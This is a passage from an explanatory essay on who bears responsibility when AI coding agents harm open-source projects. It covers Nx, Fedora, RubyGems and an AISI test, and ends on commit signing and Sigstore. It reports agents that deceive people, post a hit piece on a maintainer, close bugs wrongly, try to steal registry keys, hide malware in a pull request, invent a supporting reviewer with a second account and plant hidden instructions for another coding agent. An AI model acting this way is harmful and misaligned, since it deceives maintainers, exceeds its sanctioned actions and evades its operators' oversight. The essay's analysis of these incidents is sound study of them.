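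When Wiz published its findings on 17 August, it blamed GitHub's Copilot Autofix for the flaw because the commit on the main branch listed the tool as a co-author. But Snowflake had squashed the pull request's commits into one, which kept the co-author credit from a separate change. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* reports that The Hacker News checked the original commits and found that Autofix had changed a different file. The unsafe lines were in a commit under a Snowflake engineer's name, dated 25 August 2025, the day after the theft of Nx's token. GitHub said a human wrote them and Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to them.

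Wiz corrected its post that evening. "Just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough," its chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, conceded in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*. In the corrected post, Wiz says it is unclear whether the engineer had AI help. GitHub's review could rule out its own product but not easily another company's.

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the automated checks. Wiz says Copilot checked and passed the change. The Next Web says this contradicts GitHub's denial, but the two companies may mean different products. According to Wiz, a GitHub Advanced Security scan covered the faulty workflow and raised no alarm. Autofix, which GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) introduced, suggests repairs for problems that such scans find, so if the scan found nothing in this file, Autofix had nothing to repair. Either way, a scanner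 missed the kind of flaw that Nx's team had expected CodeQL to catch in future.

The Nx label has a similar weakness, because it applies to a whole pull request and not to particular lines. It is still stronger evidence than Snowflake's co-author credit, because the pull request that introduced the faulty workflow was labeled as generated.

### Who contributed to the harm at Nx

To separate the contributions to the malicious releases, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened without each one and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

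| Contribution | Would the harm have happened without it? | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: supplied the agent that probably wrote the unsafe line | No, unless the developer would have made the same mistake | As a type of error, yes; in this project, no |
| Submitting developer: proposed the workflow | No | Yes, GitHub's documentation warned about the trigger |
| Reviewer: approved the workflow | No, if a refusal had led to a safe version | Yes, but the proposed lines showed only part of the danger |
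| GitHub's old default: gave workflows write access | No, at least by this route | Yes, GitHub had already changed it for new projects |
| Incomplete repair: left the workflow on old branches | No | Yes, a public post had described the danger |
| Attacker: stole the token and published malware | No | The attacker intended it |

The first question is no help in dividing responsibility, because the attack needed all six contributions. It is also harder to answer for the agent than for the others. The attack would have failed without the unsafe line, but a developer working without Claude Code might have written the same line, as apparently happened at Snowflake. Whether agents increase the danger depends on how often they make such mistakes compared with the developers whose work they take over, and one incident is not enough to measure this.

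Anthropic could have foreseen this type of mistake. In December 2024, attackers exploited a similar flaw to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, and GitHub warned against the pattern in guidance from July 2025. A provider can train a model to avoid a documented error, but it cannot know which customers' repositories have an old setting that makes the error so dangerous.

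The developer and the reviewer were better placed to find out. Nx's team admits that it missed the warning about the trigger. But a check on titles looks harmless, and a reviewer who read only the proposed lines would not have seen the write access, which came from a settings page, or the publishing workflow, which was in another file. If the developer relied on Claude Code to understand the trigger and the reviewer relied on the developer, the change could have passed both without either checking the dangerous part.

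By 22 August the team had a specific warning. According to Gooding, Khan's post explained how an attacker could use the flaw to steal an npm token. On foreseeability alone, the incomplete repair therefore counts more heavily against the team than the original approval. The team did act quickly, and the remaining hole was easy to overlook. Even after Nx had tightened its publishing rules, GitHub Security Lab found two branches that still contained the workflow. Gooding notes that Khan's public post also gave attackers a head start, although Nx added instructions for reporting flaws privately only after the attack.

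GitHub had recognised the danger of write access by 2023, and Nx could itself have changed the setting. Strumpflohner identifies a different critical mistake, which was that anyone who got into the repository could publish to npm. Nx has since replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived credentials tied to its publishing workflow, and now requires a person to approve each release. These measures limit the damage a faulty script can do, whether a person or an agent writes it.

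The attacker alone intended the harm and deserves most of the blame, but victims cannot claim compensation from a group that Google Cloud still described as unknown in 2026. The later losses also had other causes. UNC6426 became an administrator because the victim company had given an automated account too many permissions, and the second wave relied on tokens that their owners and GitHub had left active. Whoever approved the title check could have foreseen a stolen token, but could hardly have foreseen the destruction of another company's servers.

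Nx's team posted its advisory about three hours after npm had removed most of the packages, offered affected users help with the clean-up, and later published the postmortem. Gooding calls this response "pretty much the gold standard". Neither the advisory nor the postmortem mentions compensation. They also leave out Claude Code, so other projects can copy Nx's new publishing rules but cannot learn what the developer asked the agent to do, what the reviewer checked, or how a better review might have caught the mistake.

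## The Fedora agent of 2026 and contributions nobody would own

At Nx, a known team had proposed, approved and repaired the faulty workflow, though its postmortem left out the agent. In the spring of 2026, developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, found an agent working under the name of a real contributor, who denied any involvement.

Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, raised the matter on 27 May in a message to the contributor, Nathan Giovannini, copying the project's developers and testers. In the message, which is in Fedora's mailing list archive, Williamson assumed that Giovannini was running an agent to fix Fedora bugs. He thought it was great that Giovannini was trying to help, but he called the results "kind of erratic".

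### What the agent did

Most of the trouble was in Bugzilla, the site where Fedora's users report faults. Fedora packages software that other projects write, so a report should stay open until a fixed version reaches Fedora's users, and the person assigned to it should be able to deliver that version. The agent had assigned dozens of reports to Giovannini's account, although as far as Williamson could tell he maintained none of the packages concerned. It had closed other reports as soon as it proposed a fix to the original project or that project merged one. Anyone who looked up such a report would have thought the fault was fixed while their own computer still had it.

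The agent had also closed reports as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that only repeated the user's description. In one case it confidently blamed the computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver from an Intel repository. Williamson considered this a difficult and potentially problematic thing to ask of a user.

His last complaint concerned Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. A GitHub account called nathan9513-aps had sent Anaconda a patch that was supposed to fix a bug that made installation fail. AI News' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a repost of an LWN article, explains that the patch instead preserved a kernel option that seemed unrelated to the bug. The patch added `split_lock_detect` to the list of options that Anaconda carries over from the installation to the finished system. This option controls how Linux reacts to a kind of memory access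 that can slow down the whole machine.

Additions to that list are routine, and another contributor had made one in March for computers with ARM processors. The agent's addition might have been acceptable too if the agent had described it accurately. But the agent presented it as the fix for a particular fault, and when a maintainer objected, it answered with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

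Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what first looked like "a new eager contributor". After a while the replies seemed a bit weird, he said, but they stayed plausible and never ignored a question. The agent appeared to do what a project expects of an accountable contributor. Reviewers usually take fluent answers as a sign that a contributor understands the code, but Williamson judged the agent's fix incorrect.

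### Two changes in Anaconda 45.5

The Anaconda team reverted the disputed change. Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that Kolman then told the list that two related pull requests had been released two days earlier in Anaconda 45.5, and suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution. The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora* (2026) dates version 45.5 to 26 May and version 45.6, which contained the reversal, to 2 June.

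It is less certain which two changes were released. Tutorial of Life's *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, lists the kernel option as one of them, but Borisov identifies neither. If the post is right, the incorrect fix was in Anaconda's newest release for seven days.

Anaconda 45.5 probably reached only people testing the next Fedora, although the Context calls it a stable release. Fedora's package records show that Fedora 44, the version for ordinary users that spring, carried Anaconda 44.30. Even for testers, the patch made a difference only if they had set that option when they started the installation.

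Williamson added in a separate message that nothing he had found so far looked outright malicious, a point he called "very important" and had forgotten to include earlier. By then he had reviewed everything the account had done in Bugzilla that year, but not its activity elsewhere. Related accounts had also sent changes to other projects, including an image viewer, a tool for openSUSE's build service, and lxqt-policykit, which helps programs on the LXQt desktop obtain administrator rights. Some of these projects accepted the changes.

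Tutorial of Life compares these targets to a shortlist of places where a backdoor would do the most damage, but an image viewer would be an odd choice for such a list. A simpler explanation is that the agent was working through Fedora's bug reports, which cover programs of every kind.

Kolman worried for a different reason, which was that the preparation for an attack like the one on xz could look very similar, with a newcomer sending harmless changes until the team trusts them. He did not claim that this was an attack. His warning is sound, but it can't help classify this case, because harmless patches could come from a patient attacker or from someone who only wanted to help.

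### The denial and three explanations

Within an hour and a half of his first message, Williamson reported that Giovannini had replied privately, saying that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. A public message in Giovannini's name soon repeated this. It added that he had regained access to his GitHub and Fedora accounts, that his official GitHub account was nathangiovannini99, and that he would use the word "NATCIOS" to mark anything he had personally checked.

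Williamson noticed that this GitHub account was an hour old. The two recent emails also did not read like Giovannini's earlier ones, and their headers, the technical details attached to each email, were fairly different. He suspected that an AI had written them or helped to, and he set out three possibilities:

1. The writer was Giovannini, somebody had stolen his credentials, and he was now back in control.
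2. The writer was Giovannini, but there had been no theft and he had controlled the agent all along.
3. The writer was an attacker who still controlled Giovannini's email and other accounts.

Williamson said he did not know which was true and did not feel qualified to determine it. He also apologised for any offence the second possibility might cause.

If the first explanation is right, Giovannini is a victim. He could help list the damage but could not explain any of the patches, because someone else gave the agent its task and has its logs. Whoever stole the credentials would owe the explanation and any compensation. Even if Giovannini protected his password poorly, Fedora would share responsibility because it allowed contributors to log in with a password alone.

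If the second explanation is right, he was the operator and, even if he meant no harm, had a duty to tell the maintainers what he had asked the agent to do and to help undo what it did. Fedora's 2025 policy, which holds the human contributor fully accountable for AI-assisted work, would apply to him directly. His denial would be a separate and arguably more serious wrong, because it sent volunteers looking for an intruder who did not exist.

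If the third explanation is right, Giovannini has said nothing, and people have been judging him by an attacker's words. No assurance from his accounts could be trusted. The code word would be worse than useless, because the attacker would use it to mark the changes they most wanted others to trust. It was weak protection anyway, since anyone who had read the public message could type it.

Almost all the evidence in the thread is about as likely under one of these explanations as under another. A victim might open a new GitHub account because the old one had a bad reputation, an operator might do it to make a fresh start, and an attacker might do it to gain another foothold. The AI-assisted prose is also weak evidence, because the email program used for the public reply was set to Italian, and plenty of people use AI tools to write in a second language.

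The dates are just as ambiguous. Williamson traced the first suspicious activity to 7 April, when the account changed a bug's severity and priority for no obvious reason. The account first reassigned a bug on 12 May, and suspicious activity was regular after that. In April, a thief could have been testing a stolen password, or the owner could have been starting to experiment with an agent. AI News found activity by Giovannini in Bugzilla since at least 2016 and in project discussions since at least 2018. This record shows that a genuine contributor once used the account, but it doesn't show who used it in May.

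Better evidence probably existed outside public view. Red Hat, GitHub and the email provider would normally have records of login times and locations, and whoever ran the agent would have had its instructions. The nathan9513-aps account is gone from GitHub, and its comments now appear under "ghost", the site's placeholder for deleted users. According to AI News, reconstructing everything the agent did on GitHub would be difficult, if not impossible. Closing a suspect account protects other projects, but it can hide evidence that would clear an innocent person.

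Some writers nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about whether the account had been hijacked. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the hijacking as a fact. Tutorial of Life calls the claim of having been hacked the "standard first move" in this kind of incident and later refers to a cover story. But a real victim would make the same claim just as quickly. No later finding about who ran the agent has come to light. LWN's *Fedora*, which covered the project's new login rules some weeks afterwards, still referred to an "alleged account compromise".

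### Repair without an operator

Fedora could protect itself without first establishing who was behind the agent. Williamson corrected the affected bug reports, then followed up on the related pull requests to warn other maintainers. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora developer, removed Giovannini's account from all its groups, which should have stopped it from reassigning or closing bugs.

Williamson had gone further in his first message, asking for the agent to be "substantially less autonomous", so that it would no longer assign bugs, change their status or post confident advice without a knowledgeable person checking first. The request was sensible and moderate, but only an operator could carry it out, and by that evening nobody admitted to being the operator.

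The incident also revived an old argument about passwords. Berrangé (2026), a Red Hat engineer, complained on the developers' list that Fedora still accepted passwords alone, although GitHub had required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) since 2023 and PyPI since 2024. Fedora had discussed requiring it after the xz attack but went no further than recommending it to its most trusted packagers. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME desktop developer quoted by It's FOSS, uses two-factor login everywhere except Fedora because it does not work properly there with another part of the login system.

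This time the project acted by requiring two-factor login for "provenpackagers", a group of experienced contributors who can change packages they do not maintain. Fedora's *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?* records seven steering committee members in favour, one abstention and nobody against. New provenpackagers had to comply at once and existing ones by 22 September 2026. Fedora's announcement only recommends two-factor login for everyone else.

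The rule probably would not have prevented the May incident. Nothing in the thread suggests that Giovannini was a provenpackager. Much of the activity was in Bugzilla, which has its own accounts and may not support two-factor login, as the Fedora developer Fabio Valentini noted in the debate. If the second explanation is right, no login rule would have helped, because the owner of an account can give an agent access to it.

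Two-factor login would still help in a dispute like this one. When accounts are hard to steal, fewer innocent people have to explain what a thief did in their name, and people are less likely to believe an operator who falsely claims a theft.

### Two agents of February 2026

Kai Gritun, the undisclosed agent that built up a record across dozens of repositories, did not use a real person's name. The projects that accepted its code could not have applied a rule about agents, because they had no reason to think they were dealing with one. They also could not have known that the usual signs of a promising newcomer, such as quick replies and steady work, were not evidence about a person in this case.

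Because the name Kai Gritun was invented, nobody would risk blaming an innocent contributor for a flaw in one of the account's patches. If the maintainers asked the account about the change, they might well get an answer, but it would come from the agent. To reach the operator, they would need help from a company that had dealt with that person, such as GitHub or the model provider. If anyone had paid for the services the account offered, the payment could also help identify the operator.

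The crabby-rathbun agent was more open about what it was. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets almost anyone set up an agent. According to Manita and Amari, it opened a matplotlib pull request on 9 February, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the request on 11 February. The agent wrote a blog post about him titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and links to the post spread on GitHub.

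According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, the agent wrote, "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection." The next day it posted an apology and promised to do better at reading projects' policies before contributing.

Matplotlib's maintainers had an easier decision than Anaconda's. They knew that an agent had sent the patch and had a rule for that, so they never merged the code. But closing a pull request could not resolve Shambaugh's complaint after the blog post, because someone had given an agent the means to publish attacks on a named person. Shambaugh could reasonably expect a correction, an explanation of how it had happened and some assurance that it would not happen again.

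The apology supplied at most part of this. The agent's promise to behave differently depends on its future instructions and any record it keeps of the promise, and the operator controls both. An operator could delete the agent and start another with no record of Shambaugh. For the same reason, SymPy's contributors were right to worry that no human would be accountable, even though the agent was easy to identify and responsive.

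### When the person named is not the person responsible

The Context responds to the Fedora incident by proposing that every patch have a person who will own it and who has something to lose by doing so. This would have worked immediately against crabby-rathbun, since no person had vouched for its pull requests. Kai Gritun is a harder case, because an agent that does not disclose what it is can tick a box to accept responsibility as easily as it can write a patch. The project would have to check that a real person was behind the name, which few volunteer projects have the time or desire to do.

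Even that check might have failed in the Fedora case. The account belonged to a real person with a ten-year record, and if it was stolen, asking for a responsible human would have led to the victim. The Context argues that checks on identity fail against a hijacked account, but it overstates how much the account's history helped the agent. That history was in Bugzilla and on Fedora's mailing lists, while Kolman's team thought it was dealing with someone new. The patch got into Anaconda because the agent's replies were persistent and plausible, and a stranger's agent could have written them too.

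Agents also make it harder to test an account owner's denial. In earlier disputes over a contribution, the work itself was some evidence of who had done it, because it took a person's time and showed their habits and knowledge. Freund relied on this kind of evidence when he doubted that an intruder was using Jia Tan's account. With an agent, an intruder could keep up weeks of mailing-list discussion with little effort, and so could an owner who later blamed an intruder.

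The agent itself may also have been taken over. Manita and Amari cite a count by the security company SecurityScorecard of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. The operator of one of these installations could say, sometimes truthfully, that a stranger had given the agent its instructions. The question would then be whether the operator was careless to leave the installation exposed, which is easier to establish than who typed a particular instruction.

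Finding the operator may not be enough to get an explanation, either. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that many people who now submit security reports don't know enough to answer follow-up questions about them. That can leave the maintainer to work out the answers, even when submitters are honest about who they are. Robinson estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and each report can take a maintainer two to eight unpaid hours.

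A project that accepts every denial gives careless operators an easy excuse, but rejecting them all would punish victims of theft. It can avoid both by requiring more evidence for more serious consequences. Suspicion is enough to suspend an account or revert a patch, because the project can restore either if it was wrong. It should have evidence that a person controlled the agent before publicly calling them responsible or demanding money from them. Fedora had plenty of grounds for removing Giovannini's access on 27 May, but no public evidence then or since would justify calling him the operator.

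## Open-source incidents caused by agents of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

Fedora's developers could not establish who had run the agent in their bug tracker, but in two other incidents in 2026 the operator was a known institution that could pay for damage. In May, agents that OpenAI was training flooded the RubyGems registry. In July, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malware into a small open-source project. Neither operator had asked for an attack on outsiders, and no harmful change entered a library in either incident.

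### Junk packages on RubyGems

Anyone can normally open an account on RubyGems and upload a package. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, report that OpenAI's agents first uploaded a package on 5 May. On 11 and 12 May the agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems closed registration to new users on 12 May and described the traffic as a denial-of-service attack, which is an attempt to overload a service. It removed more than 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the June uploads took three hours.

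These were junk packages under new names, not changes merged into a library. OODA Loop's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* notes that the attack did not compromise existing packages. The security company Socket found that many of the packages had few or no downloads and thought the packages were not designed to infect developers on a large scale, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026).

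The packages fetched meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils, including Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. To do this, the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a separate site that generates documentation for Ruby packages. They then published the results on RubyGems as further packages. All of this information was already public, and it was unclear why the agents collected it.

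The agents also tried to steal users' API keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server that was unknown at the time. This was the most dangerous part of the incident because the right keys, like the npm token stolen from Nx, could have let the agents publish new versions of established libraries. Geo News' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026), a Reuters report, says that RubyGems investigated and found no evidence that the attempts succeeded. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempts succeeded. RubyGems' finding deserves more weight because the registry could examine its own systems, while the researchers had only the published packages.

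### How outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September, four months after the flood. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded to RubyGems.

Some of their evidence was weak on its own. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rated a sample of the packages as entirely AI-generated, but this doesn't show whose AI wrote them. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai", but anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have entered the same details.

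A comparison with another incident was more persuasive. In May, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to swap answers to timed web-search tasks. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the June packages fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages targeted different but similar files. A web-retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily was mentioned in 1,397 packages.

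In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds this comparison the most convincing part of the case. It would have been hard to forge, because the packages dated from May and June and the researchers' report on the wiki came out only in September. But the 49 shared files connect the wiki agents to the 83 June packages, while the case for the 2,000 May packages depended more on their names and on a retrieval service that anybody can use.

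OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved. It told Reuters that they had used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", apparently as part of a training run. That may accurately describe what the agents were assigned to do, but it does not describe what they did, because looking up a council agenda does not require anyone else's keys. Willison points out that one agent had left a comment in its code calling the program a "malicious crawler". The comment is poor evidence of what the agent intended, but an operator who searched its agents' output for the word "malicious" would have found it.

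RubyGems could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. It had almost all the other information about the uploads, but to learn who was behind them, it needed help from either the operator or outsiders who had already studied similar agents elsewhere.

According to Willison, the researchers report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. He sees two explanations, both bad: either OpenAI could not find the incident in its logs, even after its agents had broken into the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, or it knew and decided not to contact RubyGems. The technical report that accompanied OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers agents' misuse of an internal OpenAI system in May, so the company had examined some of its records from that month by late August, though these may not have included the RubyGems activity.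 In September, OpenAI said it was still reviewing agent activity.

### The Institute's test

AISI is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, for instance to find protected data. It tested seven models on the ranges in a total of 122 runs.

In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells on a restricted basis for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

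These figures are not a reliable measure of which model is safer. The Hacker News notes that AISI has not established that the two models worked under the same conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

That agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a project whose name matched a word in the exercise's theme, which led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the agent's machine. The agent concluded that it could take control of a computer in the range by infecting this developer's software. It was wrong, because neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

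### The pull request and its second supporter

The agent sent a pull request to myNetwork, one of the developer's projects on GitHub. The request fixed a real bug, but it also contained hidden code for installing malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have infected anyone working on the project and people who later downloaded the program.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and publicly warned that it was malicious. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent then altered the code, argued with Demir and kept urging the maintainer to merge it. It claimed that the harmful part had been left behind by accident after private testing. The agent then used a second account to pose as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and thought it would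 be helpful.

Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent. He began to doubt his conclusion because two accounts disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment and assessed it with Claude's help, which confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer, ancaferro, closed the pull request for security reasons.

Jia Tan's apparent supporters had pressured Collin for months. In this case, the false support came within days, concerned a single pull request, and nearly persuaded the person who had found the malware. A project that treats favourable user comments as evidence about a change is therefore relying on something an agent can produce in any quantity.

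The agent also sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads. In a second project by the same maintainer, it posted a bug report with hidden instructions for the maintainer's coding agent. Demir found this bug report too. If the maintainer's agent had followed the instructions, the trail might have ended at the maintainer's account, much as it ended at Giovannini's in the Fedora case.

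AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the most serious attempts failed. It acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. Demir had no duty to review the code, and a small project can't count on someone like him to do so.

### What AISI had switched off

AISI's own choices created much of the danger. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI ran them without the providers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from using a model for attacks. It also gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

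Some runs also had the wrong task description. According to SC Media, agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one, so they could wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive behaviour. This seems plausible, but the error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed.

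AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The public cannot use these models in the configurations that AISI tested. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes referred to the real world and sometimes treated everything as part of the test, so it is unclear when it understood that it was dealing with real people.

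This uncertainty matters for judging the agent's intent, but much less for accountability. Demir and the maintainer were real whether or not the agent believed they were, and AISI knew that the internet was not part of its simulation. The incident was a malicious change by an agent in the sense that the agent wrote harmful code and concealed it. No one at AISI wanted that code to exist, so any fault by AISI lies in how it set up and supervised the test.

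### Detection, notice and disclosure

The two operators differed most in what they did once the harm had begun.

| | OpenAI's agents at RubyGems | AISI's agent at myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The registry noticed the flood and closed registration on 12 May | Demir spotted the malware; AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July |
| Time to attribution | About four months, through outside researchers | About an hour after AISI's alert, within AISI |
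| Notice to those affected | None before September, according to the researchers | Before AISI published its account on 4 August |
| Public disclosure | OpenAI confirmed what others had found | AISI published its own report |
| Repair | RubyGems removed packages and later fixed the flaw in its server | AISI helped GitHub remove what the agent had left behind |

AISI was faster on every count, but its monitoring was not good. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before anyone at AISI knew. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than anything designed to watch the agents, and it was triggered by data leaving through an anonymity network. If the agent had attacked the same people over an ordinary connection, AISI might have noticed much later. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped all the runs within an hour. They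 also suspended the whole organisation's access to four models.

AISI took a week from detection to publication, which is a reasonable standard for an operator. In that time it told GitHub, the maintainer, Demir and the two model providers. Notice matters even when an attack has failed, as Demir's case shows. He had spent hours arguing with what he took to be two people, and without AISI he would have had no easy way to find out he was wrong.

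At RubyGems, the lack of notice had a more practical effect. The agents tried to exploit the flaw in the registry's server in May, but RubyGems published its security advisory about the flaw only on 22 July, after others had discovered it independently. During those two months, anyone else who found the flaw could have tried to steal keys the same way. An operator that had read its agents' logs in May could have warned the registry immediately. RubyGems also had the evidence, since it hosted the packages that contained the attempts. But its security team had to search through hundreds of junk uploads without knowing their purpose, whereas OpenAI could look up what its agents had been doing and why.

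The duty to notify therefore depends on a duty to monitor, and an operator should not be able to avoid notifying by failing to monitor. If OpenAI truly did not know about RubyGems, that weakens the charge of concealment but strengthens the charge of carelessness, because its agents had sent out more than 2,000 packages and forced a public registry to stop accepting new users for four days, and security companies had written about the campaign at the time.

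The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI in one respect. AISI exists to find and publicise dangerous behaviour in AI models, so reporting its own mistake also helped justify its work. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters counted RubyGems as at least its third major incident of this kind. A company in that position has more to lose by being open, which is a reason not to leave disclosure to its discretion.

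Self-reporting also has limits, because the operator chooses what to disclose. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected earlier admissions by Anthropic and OpenAI were stunts to show off their models' power. An outside review can address such suspicions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. AISI said it intended METR to review AISI's incident too, and was still working out the scope when it published. Outside review matters more for AISI than for most operators, because AISI is a government institute with no obvious regulator above it that has the same expertise.

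Redress is harder to assess than notice. AISI's report describes removing accounts and files and informing people, but does not mention paying anyone for their time. The publicly known losses were mostly hours of work by the RubyGems team, myNetwork's maintainer and Demir. Each person's share may be too small to justify a lawsuit, even against an operator that can easily pay. A better remedy might be for the operator to offer payment for the clean-up without waiting for a claim. A registry could record the hours its staff spent, which would at least let it send the operator a bill.

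### Dividing responsibility between operator and provider

OpenAI was both operator and model provider in the RubyGems incident. It set the tasks, trained the agents and kept the logs, so it could not blame another company's model or instructions.

AISI ran a model that Anthropic had supplied, so the division of responsibility is less clear. Anthropic could say that its filters were off at AISI's request and that AISI then connected the model to the internet. The filters would probably have helped. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected that incident as unsafe. Anthropic's filters are different, but they are meant to catch requests like hiding malware in a bug fix. They might have been less useful against the second account's comment, which looked like ordinary praise.

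AISI could reply that when it switched off the filters, it was still relying on the training that providers give their models to behave well. It says it had not been clear that a model with such training needed to be told not to deceive real people. The agent invented a reviewer and lied to Demir to win an exercise, though nobody had asked it to do either. This is a failing in the model Anthropic supplied, even if AISI's mistakes triggered it. Anthropic had also agreed to let AISI disable the filters and knew that AISI would use the model to attempt cyberattacks.

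Most of the responsibility still belongs to AISI, because it controlled the agent's connection to the outside world. It could have allowed downloads of tools and blocked everything else. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to do this. It also had a recent warning, because Willison was writing about the Hugging Face attack on 22 July, three days before AISI's agents first misbehaved. AISI concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

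Anthropic's share of the responsibility depends partly on facts that probably only Anthropic and AISI know. Its share would be considerable if it had seen Mythos 5 deceive people during hard tasks and had not told AISI, but small if it had warned AISI and AISI had opened internet access anyway. Either way, a provider that lets a tester disable its filters can require other protections in exchange, such as limits on internet access and live monitoring, which are more necessary when the model has fewer protections of its own.

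The maintainer of myNetwork should not have to resolve any of this before asking for help. The maintainer should first seek an explanation or compensation from AISI, which started the agent, could stop it, and alone had the full record of what it had done. AISI could then ask Anthropic to bear part of the cost. Separately, courts in different legal systems may differ on whether to treat an agent's deceit as its operator's act when the operator did not request it.

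## What signatures and attestations prove about a release

AISI could quickly trace its agent's pull request because it had its own logs, but people outside an operator's organisation usually have only account names. Developers can make such records more trustworthy with tools that mostly predate coding agents. A signature shows that the holder of a key or account approved the exact bytes that were signed. An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. Registries use both to record a release's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was built.

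Provenance can show which source and which process produced a file, but not that the source is safe, or who really wrote it.

### Signing a commit

Anyone can set Git to record somebody else's name and email address, so the author's name on an unsigned commit does not prove who wrote it. This is partly why Russ Cox could not rule out that someone had forged Lasse Collin's name in xz.

To sign commits, a developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with GitHub. For each commit, Git uses the private key to sign the author's and committer's names, the date, the message, a reference to the previous commit and a hash of the files. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. GitHub checks the signature against the public key and, if it is valid, marks the commit as verified.

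A valid commit signature shows that the signer had access to the private key. If an agent works on the developer's computer and Git signs automatically, the agent's commits carry the developer's signature even if the developer never reads them. Merging can also discard the original signatures. When a maintainer squashes and merges a pull request on GitHub, GitHub combines the contributor's commits into a new one and signs it with its own key.

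### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Private keys are a nuisance for volunteers, who can lose them or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the permanent key with a login. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes how npm uses it:

1. The build service issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the job now running. (A person can use Sigstore too, with a token from an ordinary account login.)
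2. The signing tool creates a pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that job or account.
4. The tool signs the statement and deletes the private key.
5. It enters the signed statement in a public log, where later tampering would show.

The certificate soon expires, but the signature stays useful because the log shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. To verify a file, a user checks that the signature matches the file, that the log contains the entry, and that the certificate names the expected account or job. Without the last check, the user learns only that somebody signed the file.

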